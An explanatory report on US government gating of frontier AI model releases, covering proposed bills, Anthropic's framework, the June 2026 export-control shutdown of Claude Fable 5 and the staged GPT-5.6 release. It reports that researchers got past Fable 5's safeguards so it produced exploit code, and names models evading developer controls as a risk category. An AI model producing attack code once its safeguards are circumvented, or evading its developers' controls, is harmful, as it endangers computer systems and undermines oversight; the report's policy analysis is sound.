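# Government Approval of Frontier AI Models Before Release: Thresholds, Court Challenges, Treaties and Liability

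## What is a pre-release gate, and why do people disagree about it?

A pre-release gate is a rule that forbids a developer from releasing a highly capable AI model, or from releasing it widely, until a public authority has reviewed or cleared it. Governments have long applied such rules to aircraft and medicines. The United States has no licensing statute for AI, but in June 2026 the federal government used other means to hold back models from two companies. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals for laws specifically authorizing the government to block a release.

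The rule applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early definition: highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The word "could" is deliberate, because many of the precautions the paper proposes have to start before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. The definition excludes narrow systems, such as one that only designs toxic molecules, and the paper acknowledges that it is too imprecise for a statute. Countries and US states still disagree about definitions and scope, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

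Release means making a model available, to varying degrees, outside the company that developed it. With hosted access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and people use it through a chatbot or a programming interface. With staged access, a chosen group gets the model before everyone else. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, argues that trusted defenders of critical infrastructure should get access first. A developer can also publish the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model and modify it, including by removing its safeguards. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't withdraw the model as it could with hosted access.

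### How a gate differs from other controls

A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish or report information but leaves the decision to release with the developer. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Under voluntary testing, a government body evaluates a model but cannot block its release. American developers can submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, but they can also walk away, as Sexton complains. In October 2026 the White House and some leading companies added a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes as a path toward self-regulation.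 In practice, it can be unclear whether testing is voluntary or compulsory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June 2026 testing programme was really an involuntary approval regime. Its evidence is that the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model and that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request.

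Recall works after release. It suits hosted models and fails for published weights.

The hardest case to classify is an emergency power to block. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order temporarily suspending or restricting a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the model is still in development. If the government does nothing, the developer can release the model, whereas a gate in the strict sense would keep it unreleased. Sexton objects to the bill because it never requires anyone to decide, before a model's public release, whether to block it.

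### The parts of a gate

Anyone designing a gate has to decide eight things, and drug approval in the United States is a familiar example of each. The table compares drug approval with the options that Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, laid out in its Advanced AI Framework in June.

| Part | A new drug in the United States | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any new drug that a company wants to market | Models from a developer that trains with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research |
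| Evaluator | The company runs trials; staff of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examine the data | The developer, plus at least one independent evaluator |
| Decision-maker | The FDA | A government agency, or a court if the agency has to sue |
| Standard | Substantial evidence that the drug works, and benefits that outweigh its risks | Complete reports and a sound outside evaluation, with no finding of significant catastrophic risk after safeguards |
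| Burden of proof | On the company | Mostly on the agency, which must identify a listed violation |
| Deadline | 180 days in the statute; a target of about ten months for an ordinary application | None for the review; urgent lawsuits could go on a fast track |
| Remedy | No sale without approval; the FDA can withdraw approval later | Fines, a ban on further releases until the developer corrects the fault, and in extreme cases limits on models already in use |
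| Appeal | A hearing at the agency, then a federal court | Expedited review by a court |

The two arrangements in the table differ most in what happens when the agency does not act. A drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, while Anthropic's framework lets a developer release a model if the agency does not respond. A developer that skips the required evaluation still commits a violation and can lose the right to deploy its next model. Anthropic presents these provisions as options, and a legislature could choose stricter ones.

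The comparison with drug approval is also limited because a general-purpose model has no defined list of uses. A company that applies for drug approval names a disease and a dose, so the FDA can assess whether the drug is safe for that use. The proposals for AI models address this problem by limiting the review to a few named catastrophes.

### From a 2023 paper to the bills of 2026

The modern proposal dates from "Frontier AI Regulation", a paper by Anderljung and colleagues. Its listed contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper argued that frontier models need their own rules because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and capabilities spread quickly. It proposed safety standards, reporting that lets regulators see what developers are building,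 and a way to secure compliance, such as licensing or a supervisory authority that could penalise violations. The paper reflects the models of its time, which it said did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, though he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Transparency laws followed, with Anthropic's support. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains that support in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, saying that nobody in 2023 and 2024 knew what form the risks would take, so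 early rules might have imposed paperwork and missed the danger. He thinks this argument no longer holds. He cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to attack computer systems alarmed the security community, and calls for regulators to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, much as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft.

OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in the same month. It arrived alongside a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a provision-by-provision reading for the Institute for Security and Technology. By September, Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington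 block unsafe models*). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (release carried by Targeted News Service).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares MONITOR with its two rivals. MONITOR is a gate in the strict sense, because developers would need approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The revised FRONTIER Act keeps a blocking power but sets no binding federal safety standards. None of these is law, and Londoño (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*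 that heavier regulation would have to survive a presidential veto.

### The case for a gate

Supporters point to how much harm a model could do. Anthropic limits its framework to biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It chose these because the harm could be severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. Fines and lawsuits come after the damage, and no company could pay for a pandemic. Sexton concedes that the catastrophes are still theoretical but says the underlying cyber capabilities are not. He also argues that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. Medicines and nuclear plants are better examples than cars, since American carmakers certify the crash safety of their own vehicles.

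The argument for acting before release is strongest when developers publish a model's weights. A developer can withdraw a hosted model if a regulator discovers a dangerous capability a month after launch, but it cannot recall published weights. Huddleston (2026) replies in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that policy which keeps competitive open models from developing in the United States would hurt the country's AI industry abroad. That harm counts against a gate, but it does not change the fact that published weights cannot be recalled. A more difficult problem for supporters is that an American gate does nothing about weights published elsewhere, and the Center for American Progress counts the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot among the developers of frontier models.

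Without a gate, the company that profits from a launch also decides whether the launch is safe. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, charges in its August 2026 statement *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments within two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. The group wants testing before release and a clear procedure for prohibiting or pausing deployment. Anthropic, itself one of the leading developers, accepts the general point that "self-assessment is not enough."

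### The case against

The obvious objection to a gate is that it would delay releases. Developers release new models every few months, while Sexton, who favours a gate, acknowledges that agencies like the FDA can take years to act. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, though much of that time goes to clinical trials, which have no equivalent in a model review. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) favours collaborative testing through CAISI over a gate.

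Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, has the opposite worry: that reviews will be rushed. In comments to Axios for *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), she argued that this could easily happen to any pre-release review because companies have a commercial incentive to launch fast. She also noted that people inside a company can misuse a model before launch, and that adversaries can steal it. She proposes instead assessing the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. Her argument is a serious challenge to gates that cover only public release, but less of one to the SAFE draft, which also covers internal use.

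Both camps worry about political abuse. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, another Cato commentary, Londoño (2026) predicts that an agency with power over releases would bring regulatory capture (control of the regulator by the industry it regulates), politicised decisions and legal uncertainty. Officials could punish disfavoured companies, and the danger is greater for a product that people use to create speech. Yet he thinks the improvised restrictions of June 2026 were worse in some ways than an "FDA for AI", because a formal process at least ties decisions to specific risks, makes the reasons public and allows an appeal. Sexton makes nearly the same criticisms of the June restrictions but concludes that Congress should make vetting mandatory. Londoño also wants a statute, but a narrow one that leaves room for industry-led development. Cato and Third Way therefore agree on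 most of what went wrong in June, but disagree about whether formal procedures can prevent the abuse of a power to refuse release.

Opponents also expect a gate to protect the companies that are already ahead. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb compliance costs that would keep a startup out. Sponsors of the July FRONTIER Act respond, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, that tying the bill's duties to large research spending spares smaller firms. This does less for a challenger that has just crossed the spending threshold and must meet the same requirements as rivals with many times its revenue.

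The most fundamental objection may be that safety tests are weak. According to the American Enterprise Institute commentary, if developers with full access to their own models cannot eliminate false answers, a government certificate of safety offers "at most a false sense of security". Research gives this some support. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find no stable scientific consensus in the field and write that some emerging safety practices may undermine established methods of managing risk. Anthropic admits that a mature body of independent evaluators does not yet exist. But weak tests also undermine a developer's own assurance that its model is safe, so the objection does not settle who should decide. It does make the burden of proof more important, because weak tests will hold back harmless models if developers must prove safety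 and let harmful ones through if the government must prove danger.

A company can support a government power to block models and still define it so narrowly that an agency could seldom use it. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Anthropic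 said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

Four disputes follow from this. The first is over which models need review, and whether computing power, spending or demonstrated capability should set the threshold. The second is over who may challenge a decision in court, which could include a developer whose model the government has blocked or members of the public who think it cleared one too easily. The third is over liability. Anthropic and Americans for Responsible Innovation both hold that compliance with a federal regime should not by itself shield a developer from claims under state law, but a developer that has waited for clearance has an evident interest in the opposite rule. The fourth is over treaties, because a government can use national law to hold back a model at home while a developer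 in another country publishes the weights of one just as capable.

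## What happened when the US government restricted frontier models in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government used a letter under export-control law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. It also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, and OpenAI agreed. Both steps came within four weeks of an executive order in which President Trump disclaimed any licensing requirement for AI.

### The order of 2 June

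Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), about two months after Claude Mythos Preview alarmed security officials. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well models can attack computer systems and a voluntary framework for early access. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together.

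The order's 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, and the order does not limit how long they may have it before the public does. Summaries of the order often wrongly present the 30 days as a wait before public release.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order never defines a covered frontier model, and that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay out. Officials had argued for weeks over how restrictive and mandatory the programme should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

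### Three days of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for helping companies find and fix flaws in their own software. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told the government about the launch several times and that officials did not object. Anthropic itself said it had explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

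Relations between the administration and Anthropic were already bad. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the two failed to agree on limits to military use. The administration and Anthropic had also quarrelled over who could use the first Mythos model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so the safeguard failure was probably not the only reason for the restrictions that followed.

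On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

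### Why a bar on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown

Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, a notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a specified export. He did not order a withdrawal, but Anthropic had to apply for a licence before it provided either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", or face criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick gave no reasons for the restriction, according to a Bloomberg report published by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The legal basis was novel, and an Anthropic customer soon sued over it, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) records.

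Under export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough. Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of every user, including a Canadian working in Ohio. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check this in real time. The requirement took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply safely only by switching off both models for everyone, including Americans whose use did not need a licence.

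Lutnick apparently wanted the models taken offline. A US official told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to come down, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). If the official is right, export law gave the Commerce Department a way to force a recall without ordering one.

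### Two accounts of the safeguard failure

Anthropic accepts that Amazon's researchers got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. The company and the government disagree about how much this mattered and how Anthropic responded.

Anthropic called the failure narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* and said that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to such attempts. It later tested other models, including much weaker ones, and reported that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. Other security experts wrote to the administration that rival models had the same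 weakness. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy had told Bessent that he worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models.

Officials put much of the blame on Anthropic's attitude. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Officials also accused the company of failing to "honor" the executive order, although the framework was voluntary and did not yet exist. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

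The two accounts of that Friday can be reconciled. Anthropic did not take the models down within 90 minutes and argued that the finding was minor. Officials treated that as a refusal, while the company thought it was still discussing the evidence.

The public evidence on severity favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from the company or from an expert it gave the report to. The government says it ran its own tests but has not published the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials found something worse than Amazon did.

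### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and they met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. The talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. The US official told Axios that Anthropic maintained it had already solved the problem, but that the NSA and CAISI judged its changes inadequate. Anthropic then made further changes. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model produces. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also wrongly flags more harmless programming requests.

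Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is awkward for the government, whose own evaluators apparently thought well of the safeguards that had prompted a recall, but safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap that officials want closed.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to lift the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. He left Fable 5 under restriction and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Mythos 5 therefore returned before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could use the model, since they had approved each recipient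 of Mythos 5 and could not do the same for the public.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk of diversion, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including that it would proactively detect and address security risks. Anthropic announced its own commitments the same day. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it would give the government expanded access to the models and their safeguards before broad release, and provide staff and computing power for testing. Some of this continued earlier work with the government. The order had made early access voluntary, but Anthropic expanded its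 offer while negotiating an end to a shutdown.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's case was closer to a pre-release gate, because officials intervened before the launch. Two parts of the White House, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the president's science policy office, asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

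OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. It thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect to need government approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 companies. The limits applied to all three versions of the model, including the cheaper ones, although OpenAI judged that even the most powerful fell short of the "critical" risk level in its safety framework. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default.

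CAISI then ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given a "green light" (*Scoop*, 2026), and the model went on general release two days later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials but did not say what they were (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the delay of about two weeks made the model safer.

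### What a Commerce official told Congress

Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls at the Commerce Department. At a House hearing in July, he confirmed that the Anthropic letter had not gone through an interagency review and said that it did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but an is-informed letter does not require their formal approval.

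Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the letter and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, another part of the department. Lutnick's letter went out about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, so any evaluation of Amazon's specific finding must have been quick. Removing the controls took far longer and involved technical discussions with several agencies and approval from various agency heads.

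Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before funding more enforcement. Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the process in the June order.

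### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework. According to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026), it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials showed the framework to selected technology companies that month and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the largest companies.

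This complaint has merit, because a developer that has read the framework can plan its testing and launch dates around it, while a competitor that hasn't must guess. As late as mid-October, outsiders did not know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). There are good reasons to keep some of the tests secret, since a detailed cyberattack benchmark could help attackers and the order makes the benchmarking classified. Those reasons do not obviously apply to the deadlines, the list of participants or the name of the official who decides.

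Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. It wanted to see the framework and learn which companies were participating and what legal authority the scheme had (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Within two weeks the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

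On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The office withheld 30 records in full, totaling 60 pages, according to Reed (2026) in *White House withholds AI testing framework records*. The framework was still secret in early November.

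### Was this licensing?

The fullest argument that the government was in effect licensing models is Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He contends that the administration now decides what standards powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when companies may release them. The White House rejects this. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios after the GPT-5.6 decision. The official said that companies alone choose when and how widely to release a model, and cited the June order as a bar on mandatory licensing.

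The order's disclaimer applies only to section 3, and it means only that section 3 does not itself authorise licensing. Section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give to government departments, which would include any valid power over exports. It also denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court. Lutnick's letter, which Conner calls a stark contradiction of the order, did contradict the promise most readers would have taken from the disclaimer. But it did not breach the wording, and Anthropic could not have used the disclaimer to stop it.

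The government's conduct supports Conner more than the text does. From 12 to 30 June Anthropic was literally under a licence requirement, though its effect on American users was indirect. OpenAI received a request with no legal order behind it, but the request came less than two weeks after the Anthropic shutdown, and Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant agencies had tested and approved the model. On 13 June an administration official had told Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. That is hard to reconcile with the later statement that companies need no permission, and developers could learn from Kessler's testimony what might happen if they went ahead without it.

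Fear of being treated like Anthropic cannot explain all of OpenAI's cooperation, because OpenAI was working with officials before the Anthropic letter and already thought it might have to stagger its launch. The official who described the Mythos bar also said the administration did not regard other existing models as national security threats, which would leave most releases unrestricted.

In June and July, the government controlled the release of models at that level without the published standard, fixed deadline or route of appeal that a licensing statute would normally provide. Whether it still does depends partly on a document that outsiders cannot read. A clearer test would be whether the Commerce Department sent a letter to a developer that declined to take part and released a model as capable as Mythos anyway.

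## What law lets the US government hold back a model?

The US has no licensing statute for AI models, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law against Anthropic in June 2026. Export law gives the government fairly firm control over transfers of a model's weights to foreign people. Lutnick's letter also stopped foreign people from using a model on Anthropic's own servers, and it is doubtful that export law covers such use. Export law gives the government no direct power over releases to Americans.

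### The powers Lutnick cited

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences to export "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's export-control bureau, BIS, does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Most controls depend on a public list of items, but BIS can also impose controls without relying on the list by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which binds that company at once, without public notice or comment. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but the Anthropic letter was broader than earlier ones.

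Lutnick cited two legal powers, one of which was BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* (15 C.F.R. 744.22). It lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" of any item subject to the regulations, even one that is not on the control list, if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will serve military intelligence in China, Russia, Venezuela or certain other countries. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, so a company that receives one of these letters is unlikely to get the licence.

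Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that Lutnick used a rule about a few countries' military intelligence to restrict all foreign nationals, and adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The government's best answer is that the rule also covers diversion. A Russian intelligence officer can open an account through an intermediary in Portugal, so blocking users in Russia would not keep the model from the Russian military. That describes the risk fairly, but the same reasoning would justify a worldwide licence for almost anything that a buyer could pass on, and it gives the words "specific exports" little effect.

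The other power, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), looks like a better fit. In the U.S. Code's *Title 50 § 4817*, Congress told the Secretary to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and it expressly allowed interim controls by individual notice. But the power applies only to technology that an interagency process has already identified, and that process must include a period for public comment. Fable 5 had been public for three days when the letter arrived. In a letter published as the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the process. The government could reply that it need not identify each model by name and that BIS sought public comment on AI as a category in 2018, though seeking comment on a category does not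 identify a technology within it.

The House members also asked whether Lutnick was relying on a more general provision of the 2018 Act, which lets BIS notify individual companies that they need a licence. That provision does not depend on the identification process, so relying on it may best protect the government from a procedural challenge. But it still applies only to exports, and it is unclear what Anthropic was exporting.

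### The weights

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export to include sending an item out of the United States "in any manner". Its deemed export rule covers only technology and source code. BIS's *Deemed Exports* explains that permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees, do not count as foreign under this rule.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) considers export controls easiest to apply to a model's weights, because the weights are the technology itself. A developer that copies its weights to a server in France has sent them out of the country. A developer that gives them to a Canadian engineer in California has probably made a deemed export, but this depends on how the law classifies weights. The definition of a deemed export excludes object code, the version of a program that a machine runs and people can't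 easily read. Weights resemble object code in that respect. If the law treats them as object code and not as "technology", the developer could give them to the engineer without a licence.

The Biden administration dealt with this problem in January 2025, when its AI Diffusion Rule listed the weights of certain advanced models as controlled technology. The government never enforced the rule, and BIS formally removed the entry for weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS can still send an is-informed letter about weights, because such a letter can cover items that aren't on the list, but it can no longer cite a rule that classifies them.

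A control on weights alone would not have taken Fable 5 off the market. Customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so the control would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that these employees could include some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Export law is weakest against open-weight releases, the kind that supporters of pre-release approval worry about most. The regulations do not apply to software or technology that its owner has made public without restricting further distribution. Harvard Law Review suggests that this exception, § 734.7, could have helped Anthropic because its software was widely available. That seems doubtful, since the public could query Fable 5 but could not copy it. The exception fits open weights much better. Once a developer posts them for anyone to download and share, they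 fall outside the regulations, so BIS would have to send its letter before the upload.

BIS could narrow the exception by changing its own rules, as it did in 2020 for files for 3D-printing guns. Those files remain subject to export control even after someone posts them online. A similar rule for weights would not need a new statute, but a developer would challenge it under the First Amendment.

### Particular outputs

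A model's answers can also contain controlled technology. Rozenshtein points out that the regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. If a model tells a user in Iran how to build controlled equipment, the developer has arguably exported that information, just as an engineer would by emailing it. This theory avoids the question of whether the user received anything, because the user plainly has the answer.

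Its weakness is that it covers particular answers and not the whole model. The government would have to name a controlled item and show that the answer was necessary for developing or using it. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick identified no such item in his letter. The control list does cover technology for developing "intrusion software", a category of hacking tools, but it exempts disclosing vulnerabilities so that others can fix them. That exemption would presumably have covered many of the answers that defenders wanted from Fable 5.

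The government could still defend a wider ban as a precaution. If a model can produce controlled information on request and its safeguards do not reliably stop it, the only sure way to prevent the export is to cut off foreign users. Rozenshtein thinks the case for a blanket ban depends on whether Anthropic's filters worked, a point on which the company and the government disagreed. Harvard Law Review also objects that answers the model has not yet produced are only potential technology, and that BIS has said potential access is not a release. The outputs theory therefore supports an order to block certain kinds of answers far better than it supports the order Anthropic received.

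### Access to a running model

Lutnick's letter relied mostly on the claim that letting a foreign person use a model is an export. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, observes that the rules cover sending someone a file but are hard to apply to a model answering prompts in real time.

Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a person releases technology by letting a foreigner inspect something that "reveals" it, or by exchanging it orally or in writing. A Fable 5 user sees a prompt and a reply. Harvard Law Review argues that this reveals none of the weights, architecture or source code, and that treating it as a release is "a considerable stretch". When BIS revised its definitions, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that theoretical access to technology does not reveal it. For users abroad, the government could rely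 instead on the part of the definition that covers sending items out of the country. But only the answer leaves the country, so the government would still have to prove that the answer itself is controlled.

BIS had also told companies for years that remote use was not an export. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that exempt remote access to cloud software if the provider transfers no technology or source code. All three were still on the agency's website in June 2026. The government can argue that those opinions concerned ordinary software, which can't write a new cyberattack on request. An agency may also change its position, but courts usually expect it to acknowledge and explain the change, and Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter.

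The government's strongest reply concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of extracting its models' capabilities this way. If enough answers can transfer most of a model's capabilities, a court might accept that access to the model gradually reveals the technology.

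Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to object code. BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from it to something like the source code. By the same reasoning, access to a model should not count as a release just because the model could be distilled. The analogy is good but incomplete, because BIS wrote the object-code exclusion into its regulations and has no equivalent for AI models. Distillation may also be easier to carry out at scale than reverse engineering. Even so, the risk of distillation gives the government a reason to restrict people who send suspicious numbers of queries, but little reason to restrict a Canadian lawyer who asks a few questions a day. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the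 government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act.

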